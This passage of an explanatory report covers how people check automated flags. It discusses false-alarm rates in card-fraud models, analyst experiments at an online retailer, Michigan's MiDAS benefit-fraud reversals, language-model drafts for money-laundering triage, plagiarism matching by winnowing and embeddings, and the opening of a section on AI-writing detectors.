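People in the fraud industry often use "false positive rate" to mean the share of alerts that are wrong. Vorobyev and Krivitskaya define it as the share of blocked payments that were genuine, but their table of model results uses the usual statistical meaning, the share of genuine payments that were flagged. One model in the table has a false positive rate of 0.9% on its training data, although about 25% of its flags were wrong.

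The bank's formula may also understate the share of blocks that were false, because it divides the genuine payments by all blocked payments, including those the customer never replied about. Suppose a bank blocks 100 payments, and customers confirm 50 as genuine and 20 as fraudulent but don't reply about the other 30. The formula gives 50%, but 71% of the payments with a known outcome were genuine.

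### What better features changed at BBVA

Wedge and colleagues compared BBVA's existing system with two random forests, one that used only the details of each payment and one that also used the card's history. They set the thresholds so that each system caught about 89% of frauds, then tested them on 1.85 million payments. The existing system's false positive rate is calculated here from their counts.

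| System | False positive rate | False alarms | False share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBVA's existing system | about 16% | 289,124 | 88% |
| Payment details only | 8.9% | 162,302 | 81% |
| Payment details and card history | 2.96% | 53,592 | 59% |

Adding the customer's history removed two-thirds of the false alarms raised by the random forest without it, with almost no loss of sensitivity. A payment that looks suspicious on its own is often normal for that customer. The history features were still useful when updated only every 35 days, though PPV fell from 41% to 36%.

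If a bank screened every payment, the share of flags that were false would be much higher than the 59% found in the test. The test payments all came from cards with at least one fraud, so about 2.3% of them were fraudulent, compared with about one in 8,000 in the bank's full records. At that lower rate, with the same sensitivity and false positive rate, only about one flag in 270 would be correct. The model might do better than this on ordinary cards, whose payments may look less unusual.

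The model with the fewest false alarms missed about as many frauds as BBVA's system, but the ones it missed were worth €639,000, compared with €125,000. The researchers therefore multiplied each score by the payment amount and chose a new threshold. This reduced estimated total costs to €255,000, compared with €445,000 for the existing system, but false alarms rose to 133,254 and PPV fell to 22%. The 54% cut in false alarms that Wedge and colleagues report in their abstract comes from this second version.

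Their cost estimate helps explain why a bank would tolerate so many false alarms. They assumed that half of wrongly blocked sales would succeed on a second try and that the bank would lose a fee of 1.75% on the rest. Wrongly blocking a €100 payment then costs the bank about 88 cents on average, while missing a €100 fraud costs it €100. On those figures, it pays to block any payment with a fraud probability above roughly 0.9%. The estimate leaves out the cost of investigating the alert, the shop's lost sale and the customer's embarrassment.

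### Late labels and missing ones

A payment that goes through is labelled fraudulent or legitimate depending on whether the cardholder later reports it. At the bank in Vorobyev and Krivitskaya's study, most of these labels take about two weeks to arrive. Until then, a new kind of fraud appears in the records as legitimate spending, so a model trained on the latest payments would learn to accept it.

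The delay also makes Ant's results less certain. Han and colleagues counted outcomes received by 25 October, only 11 days after the test ended, so some chargebacks from its last weeks had probably not yet arrived. The missing chargebacks should affect all three systems about equally, so the comparison between them should mostly hold. The sensitivity figures are more certain because the first stage had ended twelve weeks before the count.

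Fraudsters adapt and honest customers change their habits. Ostroukhov and colleagues trained on only 25 months of data, partly because older records can reflect products and behaviour that no longer exist. Stripe says it can now launch an updated model within an hour, down from a day or two. But faster updates are of limited use when labels are late or missing, and Stripe had to develop new ways of labelling one type of fraud before it could train a model to detect it.

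Vorobyev and Krivitskaya refitted their models every two weeks for half a year and used them to generate new rules. On average, about 50% of the payments a rule flagged in the test sample were fraudulent, compared with about 10% in live use. They attribute the drop to differences between the test and the live system, where the new rules interacted with existing ones. Their sample may also have contributed, because it included ordinary payments from only the first minute of each hour, which made fraud look more common than it was.

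Blocked payments are even harder to label. The bank calls the customer to ask whether she made the payment, but she may not answer. Vorobyev and Krivitskaya call the unanswered cases a blind spot, and their bank records the outcome as undefined. A missing answer doesn't prove fraud, because an honest customer may have paid with another card. If the bank had let a fraudulent payment through, the customer would probably have complained, but the bank doesn't get that evidence when it blocks the payment.

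A mistaken flag can therefore lead to more mistaken flags. If a bank declines nearly every first purchase from a certain country, it collects few examples of honest ones, and the next model's training data contains little evidence for treating them differently. Ant avoided this in the first stage of its test because none of the three systems acted on its scores, so Ant could see how flagged payments turned out. This method lets some frauds succeed, but a bank could limit its losses by letting through only a small random sample of the payments it would normally decline.

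### How many declined payments were honest?

Without such a sample, estimates of wrongly declined payments come mostly from surveys. Wedge and colleagues cite a 2015 report by the consultancy Javelin Strategy & Research. According to the report, about one in six customers had had a valid payment declined in the past year, and only one in five payments declared fraudulent was actually fraudulent. Vorobyev and Krivitskaya cite a 2017 survey by the Merchant Risk Council, a trade body, in which online retailers rejected 2.6% of orders on average, at least 10% of which should have been accepted.

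The first source implies that four in five flags were wrong, and the second implies that at least one in ten rejections was wrong. The two figures measure slightly different things, because a retailer may reject an order only after further checks. Neither customers nor retailers are well placed to judge whether a refusal was justified. A customer knows that her payment was honest but not why the bank declined it, and a retailer seldom learns what would have happened if it had accepted the order. The test results from BBVA and the public dataset are closer to Javelin's figure, although they concern flags rather than final refusals.

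Javelin also put the value of wrongly blocked sales at $118 billion, compared with $9 billion for actual card fraud. This comparison exaggerates the damage, because some customers will have tried again or used another card, and a shop that loses a sale keeps the goods and so loses only the profit. Still, 26% of the shoppers whose cards were declined bought less from that merchant afterwards, and 32% stopped buying there. These losses fall mainly on the merchant, and the bank leaves them out when it calculates what a false alarm costs.

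## How much do human fraud analysts add?

A retailer can save some of these sales by having a person review doubtful payments before it refuses them. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) tested how well this works at a large, unnamed online retailer.

### The review band

The retailer's model, a random forest, gives each payment a score from 0 to 1,000. The system approves payments that score below 500 (82.1% of the total) and declines those that score above 617 (3.2%). Payments in between, the review band, go to a fraud analyst. The retailer's own rules also send 6.2% of all payments to review from outside the band. Analysts therefore see about 15% of all payments if the figures for automatic decisions already exclude these extra cases, and about 21% if they don't.

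About 15% of the payments in the band were fraudulent, so an analyst reviews nearly six legitimate payments for every fraudulent one. She sees the billing and delivery addresses, the items, the buyer's approximate location and device, and the history of the card or account. She can approve the payment, decline it, or escalate it to a senior colleague, who investigates further and may contact the customer.

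Analysts do not normally see payments that are approved or declined automatically, so even perfect analysts could not stop a fraud that scores 480 or approve an honest payment that scores 630.

### Faster decisions, similar losses

In the experiment, three professional analysts judged past payments from the band, 500 in each of seven conditions. They first saw only the payment details, then the details with the model's score, and finally both with an explanation of the score. The explanation listed the six features that had most affected the score, in red if they pointed towards fraud and in green if they pointed away from it. The real explanations came from three common methods (TreeSHAP, TreeInterpreter and LIME). There were also two kinds of placebo explanation, one listing random features and the other listing irrelevant details, such as the seconds in the payment's time stamp.

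| What analysts saw | Seconds per payment | Accuracy | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Escalated | Revenue lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details only | 79.2 | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 5.9% | 9.5% |
| Details and score | 51.3 | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 2.2% | 8.9% |
| With TreeSHAP | 67.3 | 81.9% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 3.2% | 9.7% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 65.6 | 80.9% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 2.8% | 10.0% |
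| With LIME | 57.7 | 83.2% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 2.6% | 11.6% |
| With random features | 56.3 | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 1.2% | 9.0% |
| With irrelevant details | 62.2 | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 1.6% | 9.7% |

The last column is the researchers' main measure. It compares the money lost through wrong decisions with what the retailer would have earned if every decision had been right:

revenue lost = (0.8 × value of honest payments declined + 3 × value of frauds approved) / (4 × value of all honest payments)

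The researchers valued an honest payment at four times its amount because they included the customer's future purchases, which they put at three times the current one. For a wrongly declined payment, they assumed a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing the future purchases, so the expected loss is 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8 times the payment. They set the cost of a missed fraud at three times the payment to cover the goods, the fees and the risk of attracting more thieves.

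The score raised accuracy by almost six percentage points, but the loss fell by only 0.6 points, which could be due to chance. Analysts who saw the score declined fewer honest customers and caught about the same share of frauds, roughly half. By the researchers' estimates, a missed fraud costs nearly four times as much as a wrong refusal of the same size, so the losses depended mostly on missed frauds, which the score did not reduce. Those estimates are based partly on the analysts' opinions. The same change in decisions would be worth more to a retailer whose customers are more likely to leave after a refusal.

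Accuracy is as misleading for analysts as it is for fraud models, because approving every payment in the band would be right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were in any condition. If frauds and honest payments were about the same size, approving everything would lose about 13% of the possible revenue and declining everything would lose 20%. The analysts lost 8.9% with the score and 9.5% without it, so they probably saved the retailer around four percentage points of that revenue compared with approving everything. The experiment never had the software decide alone, so it does not show whether the analysts did better than a single threshold somewhere inside the band.

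The same weights imply that the retailer should decline a payment only if the probability of fraud is above about 21%. For BBVA, the Spanish bank discussed earlier, the threshold was about 0.9%, because that calculation counted only the bank's lost fee as the cost of blocking a payment. A retailer that bears the cost of lost customers has far more reason to pay for human review.

Payments took 28 seconds less on average with the score, counting the ten minutes that the researchers added for each escalated payment to allow for the senior colleague's work. At the escalation rates in the table, about 22 of those seconds came from fewer escalations and only about six from faster decisions by the analysts. The analysts said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score and 12% without it, although they caught no more fraud with it. Practice may explain part of the change, because everyone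 judged payments without the score first.

Explanations neither improved accuracy nor reduced losses, and analysts took longer with all of them, significantly so with TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter. Sensitivity was lower in every condition with an explanation than with the score alone, but not significantly, and each condition contained only about 75 frauds. Yet analysts were sure of 36% of their decisions with LIME. They noticed that the placebo explanations were poor and rated the information much lower, but they escalated no more payments and performed about as well. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the analysts had learned to ignore explanations by then. One analyst told them that ignoring explanations that made no sense sped up the work.

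### Why an earlier experiment found the opposite

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) reports an earlier, similar experiment with the same retailer and the same three analysts. Showing the score saved time there too, about 15 seconds per payment, but accuracy fell from 62% to 51%, close to chance. Adding explanations raised it to between 57% and 60%. From this experiment alone, a retailer would conclude that it should hide the score, or at least explain it.

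The designs differed. Jesus and colleagues picked payments so that half were fraudulent, did not let the analysts escalate, and counted every error equally. They used only 200 payments for each of the two conditions without explanations. The fall in accuracy had a p-value of 0.08, which they counted as significant under their threshold of 0.10.

Amarasinghe and colleagues attribute much of the contrast to the artificial mix of payments, but reweighting the earlier results does not remove it. If the analysts had kept the same sensitivity and false positive rate with 15% fraud, their accuracy would still have fallen, from about 77% without the score to 72% with it. The mix could also have changed how the analysts judged. They were used to a queue in which one payment in seven was fraudulent, so their usual caution would be too weak for a set in which half the payments were. That would explain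 why they missed so many frauds, but not why they did worse when they could see the score. Chance is a plausible explanation for part of that drop.

The later experiment deserves more weight because it used more payments and was closer to the real job. Neither experiment can show what analysts elsewhere would do, because both studied one client of the fraud-detection company Feedzai and three people made all the decisions. Feedzai employees also helped write both papers.

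### Fraud findings in Michigan, with and without staff

A much larger record comes from Michigan, where a state agency used software called MiDAS (Michigan Integrated Data Automated System) to look for fraud among people who claimed unemployment benefits. It is useful here because the state later reviewed two sets of accusations, one decided automatically and one in which investigators had taken part. MiDAS relied largely on fixed rules, and benefit claims differ from card payments, so its error rates cannot be applied to a bank's model.

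The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described how MiDAS handled claims in *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020). MiDAS flagged a claim when other records, such as reported income, did not fit it. The system then generated a questionnaire, used a logic tree to reach a decision, and could then issue a notice and start collecting money. A person could carry out any of these steps except generating the questionnaire. According to the Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), claimants were found to have committed fraud if they did not return the questionnaire or if they ticked certain answers.

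Many flags came from a formula that divided a person's earnings for a quarter evenly over all its weeks, which the court in *Cahoo v. SAS Inst* called "income-spreading". Suppose a woman earns $6,500 in the first seven weeks of a 13-week quarter, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other six. The formula gives her $500 of income in every week, so she appears to have worked while claiming.

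Michigan stopped automatic fraud decisions in August 2015. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, 2017) reports the final results of the state's review.

| Who made the original finding | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then referral to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

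The most commonly quoted figure is 93%, which Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported when the state had reviewed only some of the cases. The University of Michigan (2024) still used it in an explainer. For decisions the computer made alone, 85% is the better figure because it comes from the completed review, though it excludes 4,955 cases that people had already settled on appeal.

Investigators seem to have made a large difference. If the flags they received were as unreliable as the others, and they confirmed every real fraud, they must have cleared about six in seven of the wrong flags to bring the share of wrong penalties down to 44%. But the cases were not randomly assigned, and those sent to investigators may have been stronger to begin with. The review also covered only cases that ended in a penalty, so it does not show how many accusations investigators stopped.

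Even so, about 10,000 findings that had gone to an investigator were later reversed. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives the reasons for the first 6,872 reversals among cases with some staff involvement. In 72% of them, the original finding was based on averaged quarterly wages. An investigator who accepted those averages would have reached the same wrong answer as the computer. Catching the error required weekly wage records from the employer, which the agency says were often hard to get.

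A reversal does not always mean that the claimant was owed the money. The agency says most people whose findings it reversed had received benefits they weren't entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud, though this is its own account of its mistakes. Michigan law requires an intentional misrepresentation or omission, and MiDAS was badly suited to judge intent because neither a mismatch in the records nor an unanswered questionnaire proves it.

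The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022) describes two claimants' cases. Teddy Broe didn't respond to the agency's messages because they went to an online account he had stopped using when his benefits ended. The agency charged him more than $8,000. Grant Bauserman protested a bill for $19,910, but the agency took his tax refund before looking at his evidence. It eventually cleared both men and returned the money. Human review corrected both findings, but only after the agency had acted on them.

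### More alerts than people can examine

Requiring a person to make every decision creates a backlog if there aren't enough reviewers. According to Michigan Capitol Confidential's report on a state audit, the Michigan agency recorded 2.1 million fraud investigations between January 2020 and December 2022. About 800,000 were still open at the end of that period, and the agency had made no payments related to nearly 80% of them. Honest claimants may therefore have gone without benefits while they waited, even with no false fraud finding against them.

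Banks face a similar problem when they check for money laundering by looking for transfers that may disguise the proceeds of crime. An analyst dismisses each alert, keeps the customer under watch, or escalates the case for a fuller investigation and possibly a report to the authorities. Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026), in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, describe a common industry complaint that rules produce many alerts that rarely lead to a report but still take time to review and document. In their test on artificial data, simple rules caught 78% of the suspicious cases, but 82% of the alerts they escalated were false. Sharma (2026), in *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, cites an estimate by the software company Nasdaq Verafin that false alerts take up about 27% of financial-crime teams' working hours.

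Alert fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from dismissing one false alert after another. Neither the estimates of wasted hours nor the experiments at the online retailer measured it. One of the retailer's analysts said the later experiment was much less stressful than the real job, because there were fewer payments to review in the time available. The analysts also said that managers change their targets, for example to speed up decisions around Black Friday. The analysts may therefore be less accurate on a busy day than the table shows.

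People often miss rare targets in laboratory searches and on mammograms, which is good reason to expect fatigue in money-laundering checks too. That fatigue would be hard to detect, because laundered money usually has no victim watching the account. A cardholder complains about a fraud that an analyst let through, but a wrongly dismissed laundering alert may never be discovered.

### Asking the customer

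For card payments, a bank or shop can avoid some of its analysts' work by asking the customer whether she made the purchase, which an analyst would have to infer from addresses and devices. Michigan's review suggests that contacting people directly can also help with benefit claims. In 15% of the reversals among cases with staff involvement, the agency had reached the claimant and obtained new information.

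Amarasinghe and colleagues assumed that a senior analyst who could contact the customer always reached the right decision. They based this on conversations with the analysts and did not measure it. When the customer does not answer, the bank has to decide how to classify the case. The Eastern European bank described earlier recorded such cases as undefined, while MiDAS treated an unreturned questionnaire as fraud. A customer's confirmation is also unreliable if a thief controls her phone or a swindler has persuaded her to make the payment herself.

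Asking also takes time when a person has to do it. Sending every payment in the retailer's review band to a senior analyst, at ten minutes each, would take about twelve times as long as the present arrangement. An automatic text message takes much less staff time, but no analyst would be there to notice if the answer looked odd.

### When a language model prepares the case

Software companies now offer language models as another way to save analysts' time. The model collects the evidence on an alert, recommends a decision and writes the reasons for it. The analyst then reads the result.

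Sharma tested a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, in this role on PaySim, an artificial set of mobile-money transfers. A conventional classifier scored the transfers first, and the language model then investigated 60 cases with uncertain scores, half of them fraudulent. It could look up the transfer's details, the classifier's score with an explanation, the accounts' links to other accounts, and the most similar past cases. It had to give a verdict of fraud, not fraud or escalate, with a written rationale.

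The language model was right in 39 cases. Treating every classifier score of at least 0.5 as fraud would have been right in 43. The two methods disagreed on eight transfers, all of which the classifier flagged as fraud and the language model called legitimate. Six were frauds. With so few disagreements, that split could be chance. The language model, Llama 3.3, dates from 2024, and a stronger one might do better. It is more worrying for a reviewer that the model often gave a coherent rationale for its wrong verdicts too.

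One of the missed frauds was a withdrawal of 411,566.70 through an account that had received money from nine senders. The classifier put the probability of fraud at 0.677. The language model's rationale listed this score as the strongest evidence and included a note that the nine senders might be suspicious. It still classified the withdrawal as legitimate, because the most similar legitimate case in its reference set was a closer match than the most similar fraud. A careful analyst could object to that reasoning because the rationale included the facts that counted against its conclusion. If it had left out the score and the senders, she would have had to open the records herself to find grounds for an objection.

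The language model never escalated a case, although all 60 were uncertain. Sharma therefore tried a rule that sends a case to a person when the language model contradicts a fairly confident classifier. The rule caught two of the six new errors, and Sharma devised it after seeing the results.

Torres and colleagues focused on making the drafts easier to check. Their system gives a language model a numbered bundle of evidence, including the customer's records, the transfers and the bank's policies, and requires it to cite an item for each claim. Another program rejects drafts that cite items not in the bundle or get amounts or dates wrong. The system then removes or changes a piece of evidence and runs the model again to see whether its decision and reasons change as they should.

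| | Language model alone | With evidence retrieval | With retrieval and changed-evidence checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations that exist | 62% | 96% | 98% |
| Sentences that their citations support | 54% | 83% | 88% |
| Rate of wrong numbers | 11% | 6% | 3% |
| Rate of invented policies | 14% | 5% | 2% |
| Suspicious cases escalated | 60% | 73% | 75% |

Requiring evidence made a large difference. The full system escalated three quarters of the suspicious cases, compared with 66% for a conventional classifier. But about one sentence in eight in its explanations lacked the support its citation implied. When the researchers removed an important piece of evidence, the model's explanation changed properly in only 76% of tests. In the rest, its decision may not have been based on the evidence it cited.

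These figures come from artificial data and automatic scoring. Sharma did not test the drafts on analysts, and Torres and colleagues did not measure analysts' decisions. The closest evidence of how people would respond is from the online retailer, where explanations made analysts more confident but not more accurate. A fluent page of reasons could have a stronger effect than a list of six features.

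How much the analyst still checks depends on how she uses the draft. If she reads only the summary, she can spot a conclusion that doesn't follow from the facts given, as in the case of the nine senders, but not a missing fact or a misread record. If she reopens every record, she can find those errors too, but she does most of the work the draft was meant to save. If she opens only the cited items, she can find a wrong amount but not a transfer the model overlooked.

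Better drafts also make it harder to stay alert. When 98% of citations exist, an analyst has to check about 50 on average to find one that the model invented, and may reasonably decide to stop checking. A bank can test whether its analysts still catch such errors as Evans and colleagues did with mammograms, by slipping drafts with known mistakes into the ordinary queue, including some that omit a decisive fact, and counting how many the analysts approve.

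## How does text matching find plagiarism, and what is left for the reader to judge?

A teacher can check the evidence in a similarity report more easily than an analyst can check a language model's draft, because each match comes with a source that the teacher can open and compare. But she sees only the matches that the software found. Because software cannot compare an essay word by word with billions of pages, it reduces each text to a small set of numbers, called fingerprints, and looks these up in an index of sources.

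### From a sentence to fingerprints

Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken (2003), in *Winnowing*, describe one way to choose the fingerprints, which the service MOSS uses to find copied programming assignments. Suppose the index contains a local history with the sentence "Heavy rain flooded the old town twice in one spring." The software first normalises the sentence by removing capitals and punctuation, so that trivial changes cannot hide a match. It then cuts the text into overlapping sequences. Schleimer and colleagues use sequences of characters, but three-word sequences are easier to follow. A formula called a hash function turns each sequence into a number. The same sequence always gives the same number, and two different sequences almost never share one. The numbers here are invented:

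| Sequence | Hash |
|---|---|
| heavy rain flooded | 52 |
| rain flooded the | 31 |
| flooded the old | 77 |
| the old town | 18 |
| old town twice | 64 |
| town twice in | 45 |
| twice in one | 90 |
| in one spring | 26 |

An index of every hash would be larger than the texts, so winnowing keeps only some. It moves a window, here three hashes wide, along the list one hash at a time and keeps the smallest hash in each window. The first window holds 52, 31 and 77, so 31 becomes a fingerprint. The next holds 31, 77 and 18, so 18 becomes another, and it is also the smallest in the following two windows. The last two windows add 45 and 26. The index stores these four fingerprints with the document's name and their positions in it.

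A student then writes, "The storm flooded the old town twice, ruining the harvest." The five shared words produce the hashes 77, 18 and 64, which fill a whole window, so the software selects 18 again, whatever the words on either side. It looks up 18, finds the local history and marks the match.

With sequences of length k and windows of w hashes, winnowing always detects any shared run of at least w + k − 1 words or characters (five words in the example). It ignores runs shorter than k, which are usually coincidences. On 500,000 web pages, with sequences of 50 characters and windows of 100 hashes, Schleimer and colleagues kept about 2% of nearly two billion hashes and were still guaranteed to find any shared run of 149 characters, or roughly 30 words. A simpler rule that kept every hash divisible by 50 needed about as much storage but left one stretch of almost 30,000 characters without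 a fingerprint, so copying from that stretch would have gone unnoticed.

If the student had written "flooded the ancient town twice", all three shared sequences would have changed and the software would have found no match. This index produces no match when a writer replaces at least one word in every three.

### Matching by meaning

Newer methods compare meaning. A neural network turns each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and passages with similar meanings get similar lists. A reworded passage can therefore match its source even if the two share no run of words. If the network was trained on text in several languages, a translation can match too.

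*Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2025* (Greiner-Petter, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on pairs of scientific articles. In about 70% of the pairs, a language model had reworded paragraphs from one article and put them into the other. In most of the others, the model had only reworded some of an article's own text, so a program could not do well just by spotting machine-written prose. Software that searched for shared word sequences found 8% of the copied text, while the best embedding model found 82%. PPV was 59% for the word-sequence software and 58% for the embedding model, and would be lower among ordinary manuscripts, where plagiarism is rarer.

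On an older test collection, sequence matching found 35% of the copied text, and 99% of what it flagged was copied. The embedding model found 45%, but only 71% of what it flagged was copied. The researchers had tuned the embedding model on the newer data, which may partly explain its false matches. A match in meaning is also weaker evidence of copying, because two writers can express the same thought independently.

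Each of these pairs already included the right source, but in the 2026 competition teams had to find it. Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026*, had language models merge two to four articles into a fake paper and asked teams to find the originals among 100,000 articles. The best system searched for each sentence separately, by words and by meaning, and its top ten results contained 85% of the sources on average. A system that matched only words, paragraph by paragraph, found 63%. Each fake paper had about three sources, so even a perfect list of ten would include about seven articles that weren't sources. The task may have been easier than real cases, because the researchers selected fake papers that kept recoverable traces of their sources.

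### Why the percentage is not a plagiarism score

Suppose a law student has done nothing wrong, but her 3,000-word essay scores 30%, meaning that 900 of its words match text in the index. Properly referenced quotations from statutes and judgments account for 420 of them, the reference list for 330, the essay question and the university's cover sheet for 90, and standard legal phrases for 60.

Another student's 3,000-word essay scores 5%, which means that 150 words match another text. Those words are a single paragraph that he copied from a journal article without quotation marks or a reference, and it contains the essay's main argument. His next two pages paraphrase the same article, so the software finds no match in them. A teacher would see this by opening the article, but will miss it if they ignore scores below 10%.

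Software can be set to exclude quotations and reference lists. However, Higgins, Lin and Evans (2016), in *Plagiarism in submitted manuscripts*, note that iThenticate, a Turnitin product that many journals use, sometimes fails to exclude them. Even when these are excluded, other harmless matches remain. *Converting Access Microbiology to an open research platform* describes a small trial in which ten accepted articles scored 15.3% on average. Most matches were short pieces of text such as affiliations, funding statements and phrases common in the field, though some articles also contained longer sentences identical to earlier work.

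Students can misread the similarity score too. *Exploring the Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Education* (2025) warns that those who can see their score and resubmit may conclude that rewording the highlighted passages is enough. Rewording lowers the score, but the ideas still come from someone else.

### What the tools found in tests

Foltýnek, Dlabolová and colleagues tested 15 tools in 2018 and 2019 on documents they had deliberately plagiarised in eight languages (*Testing of support tools for plagiarism detection*, 2020). They took text from Wikipedia, open-access papers, student theses and online articles, copying some passages unchanged and altering others by substituting synonyms, rewriting by hand or translating. Two or three researchers then scored each report from the tools on a scale from 0 (the tool had found one sentence or less) to 5 (it had found all or almost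 all of the copied text). The first column of figures below shows average scores across all the tools.

| Type of copying | All 15 tools | Turnitin | Turnitin, Wikipedia sources only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2.4 | 2.8 | 4.9 |
| Synonyms | 1.9 | 2.5 | 4.2 |
| Rewritten by hand | 1.1 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Translated | 0.3 | 0.3 | – |

Turnitin found nearly everything the researchers had copied unchanged from Wikipedia, but much less when they included other sources. Rewording cannot explain that drop, so its index probably lacked some of the sources. Only one of the 15 tools found a Czech thesis freely available on a university website.

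Results also varied by language. Turnitin scored 3.7 in English and 1.2 in Latvian, whereas PlagiarismCheck.org scored 2.1 in English and 3.8 in Latvian. These scores don't isolate the effect of language, because the sources also differed, but a Latvian university could not have relied on the English results to choose a tool.

Akademia, which compared meaning and let users choose the language of the translation, was the best tool for translated text. It scored 1.1, and no other tool scored above 0.5. In translated documents, the other tools mainly matched the references, which look much the same in any language. A teacher who excludes the reference list to get a fairer percentage therefore loses one of the few clues that the text was translated.

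The tools also marked some correctly quoted text. Foltýnek and colleagues recommend replacing the single percentage with details such as the number of matches and the length of the longest one.

The products have changed since 2019, but later work describes similar gaps. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) reprints an older test in which Turnitin gave no suspiciously high percentages for text from theses, even for paragraphs copied word for word. *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (2025) examined research proposals written by language models, some of which restated published work in new words. Turnitin scored 0% in its comparison of detectors. Experts in an earlier study had also failed to notice that one of these proposals closely followed an existing paper, probably because they were judging its novelty and feasibility, not looking for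 a source. The researchers behind the original paper confirmed the plagiarism when they saw the proposal.

### Thresholds at one journal

Higgins and colleagues measured what happens when a journal relies on a fixed percentage. They ran 399 manuscripts submitted to *Genetics in Medicine* through iThenticate, and Higgins read the highlighted passages. She counted a manuscript as plagiarised if even one sentence shared 80% of its words with a published paper. She left out methods sections, standard definitions and sentences that could hardly be worded differently.

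She found 66 plagiarised manuscripts, with scores from 9% to 53%. The other 333 had scores from 0% to 39%, so no threshold could separate the two groups. The counts below are calculated from the published sensitivity and specificity for each threshold.

| Threshold | Plagiarised manuscripts flagged (of 66) | Harmless manuscripts flagged (of 333) | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 63 | 172 | 27% |
| 15% | 56 | 65 | 46% |
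| 20% | 46 | 31 | 60% |
| 30% | 17 | 4 | 81% |

The researchers identify 15% as the threshold that best balances sensitivity and specificity, yet more than half of its flags would be wrong, so an editor who rejected papers on the percentage alone would mostly reject honest work. According to *Upgrading instructions for authors of scholarly journals*, some journals treat 10% as unacceptable. At *Genetics in Medicine*, a 10% threshold would have caught seven more plagiarised manuscripts than the 15% threshold and flagged 107 more harmless ones.

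Higgins spent an average of 5.9 minutes reading the report on a plagiarised manuscript and one minute on a harmless one, or about 12 hours for all 399. If she had read only the reports on the 121 manuscripts that scored at least 15%, she would have needed six to seven hours at the same pace, but would have missed ten plagiarised manuscripts. A journal of this size therefore has time to open every report. A university with 20,000 essays would need about 600 hours, which makes a threshold far more tempting.

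The sensitivity figures cover only plagiarism that the software could match, because Higgins judged only highlighted passages. If an author had translated a whole paper or reworded it thoroughly, the manuscript would have counted as harmless.

### Would another reader reach the same verdict?

There is little evidence on how consistently teachers, integrity officers and editors judge the same report. Higgins made all the judgements in her study, so it can't show how often two editors would agree, but the manuscripts' histories suggest disagreement. The journal had accepted nine of the 66 before the study. For four of these, its editors had asked for rewrites of passages that overlapped with the authors' own earlier work. Two others contained phrases that were hard to word differently, and three appeared with one paragraph similar to published papers. Of the 57 that the journal had rejected,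 37 later appeared elsewhere, 34 of them with almost exactly the same text. The other journals had either not checked them or not considered the overlap serious.

Part of the disagreement is about the rules. Authors had reused their own published text in 35 of the 66 manuscripts, and editors still debate how serious such reuse is. *Plagiarism detection*, an editorial from 2012, mentions 5%, 10% and 100 words as possible limits and says that editors should never reject a manuscript on the report alone. Authors seldom know which limit applies. *How do oncology journals approach plagiarism?* reports that 207 of 241 journals stated a checking method on their websites, but hardly any gave information about similarity scores.

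Researchers could measure consistency by giving the same reports to many teachers and editors and comparing their verdicts. If they hid the percentage from half of the readers, they could also learn how much it influences verdicts that should depend on the passages.

### Opening the source

Readers of similarity reports have better evidence than most people who check a machine's flags, because they can compare the two passages directly. A radiologist has no second document that settles whether a shadow is cancer. Schleimer and colleagues report that MOSS seems to produce no false positives, meaning that the text it marks as shared really is shared. The teacher has to decide what the overlap means. She can see whether the student used quotation marks and gave a reference, whether the source is older than the essay, and whether the wording is standard in the field. She can also show the student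 both passages and ask for an explanation.

This advantage depends on how the tool presents its matches. In the test by Foltýnek and colleagues, only four tools showed the passage and its source side by side online, and only one did so in its downloadable report. A disciplinary committee may see only the downloaded report. If the source is an essay by a student at another university, the teacher may not be able to open it.

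Language models can help find reworded passages. *OpenNovelty* (2026) describes a tool in which a language model looks for passages of at least 30 words that closely resemble an earlier paper. A separate program then confirms that both passages appear in the two papers, which guards against invented quotations. The designers leave the verdict to a person because the overlap may have an innocent explanation, such as one paper being an extended version of the other.

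The comparison is harder when two passages share an argument but hardly any words, because the teacher needs to know the subject well enough to tell a borrowed idea from common knowledge. *Overview of PAN 2026* (2026) notes that the exact boundaries of a copied paragraph matter less once software can paraphrase thoroughly. If the matching software finds no source, a sudden change of style or references that don't fit the essay may still make the teacher suspicious, but she then has to find the source herself.

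## Can a person check an AI-writing detector's score?

A language model generates new sentences, so an essay it wrote may have no source for matching software to find. Many universities have therefore added AI-writing detectors, which judge a text by its style.

### From word probabilities to a percentage

A language model writes one word, or part of a word, at a time. At each step it gives every possible next word a probability and picks one, usually one of the more likely. A detector can run the same calculation on a finished text to see how probable each word was. People choose improbable words more often than models do.

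The usual summary of these probabilities is perplexity. For a text of n words with probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Suppose four words in a row have probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Their perplexity is about 2.8, as if the model were choosing each time among roughly three equally likely words. If the two middle words were more surprising, with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.02, perplexity would be about 8. Low perplexity suggests that a machine wrote the text, but a person who writes plainly in common words also produces it.

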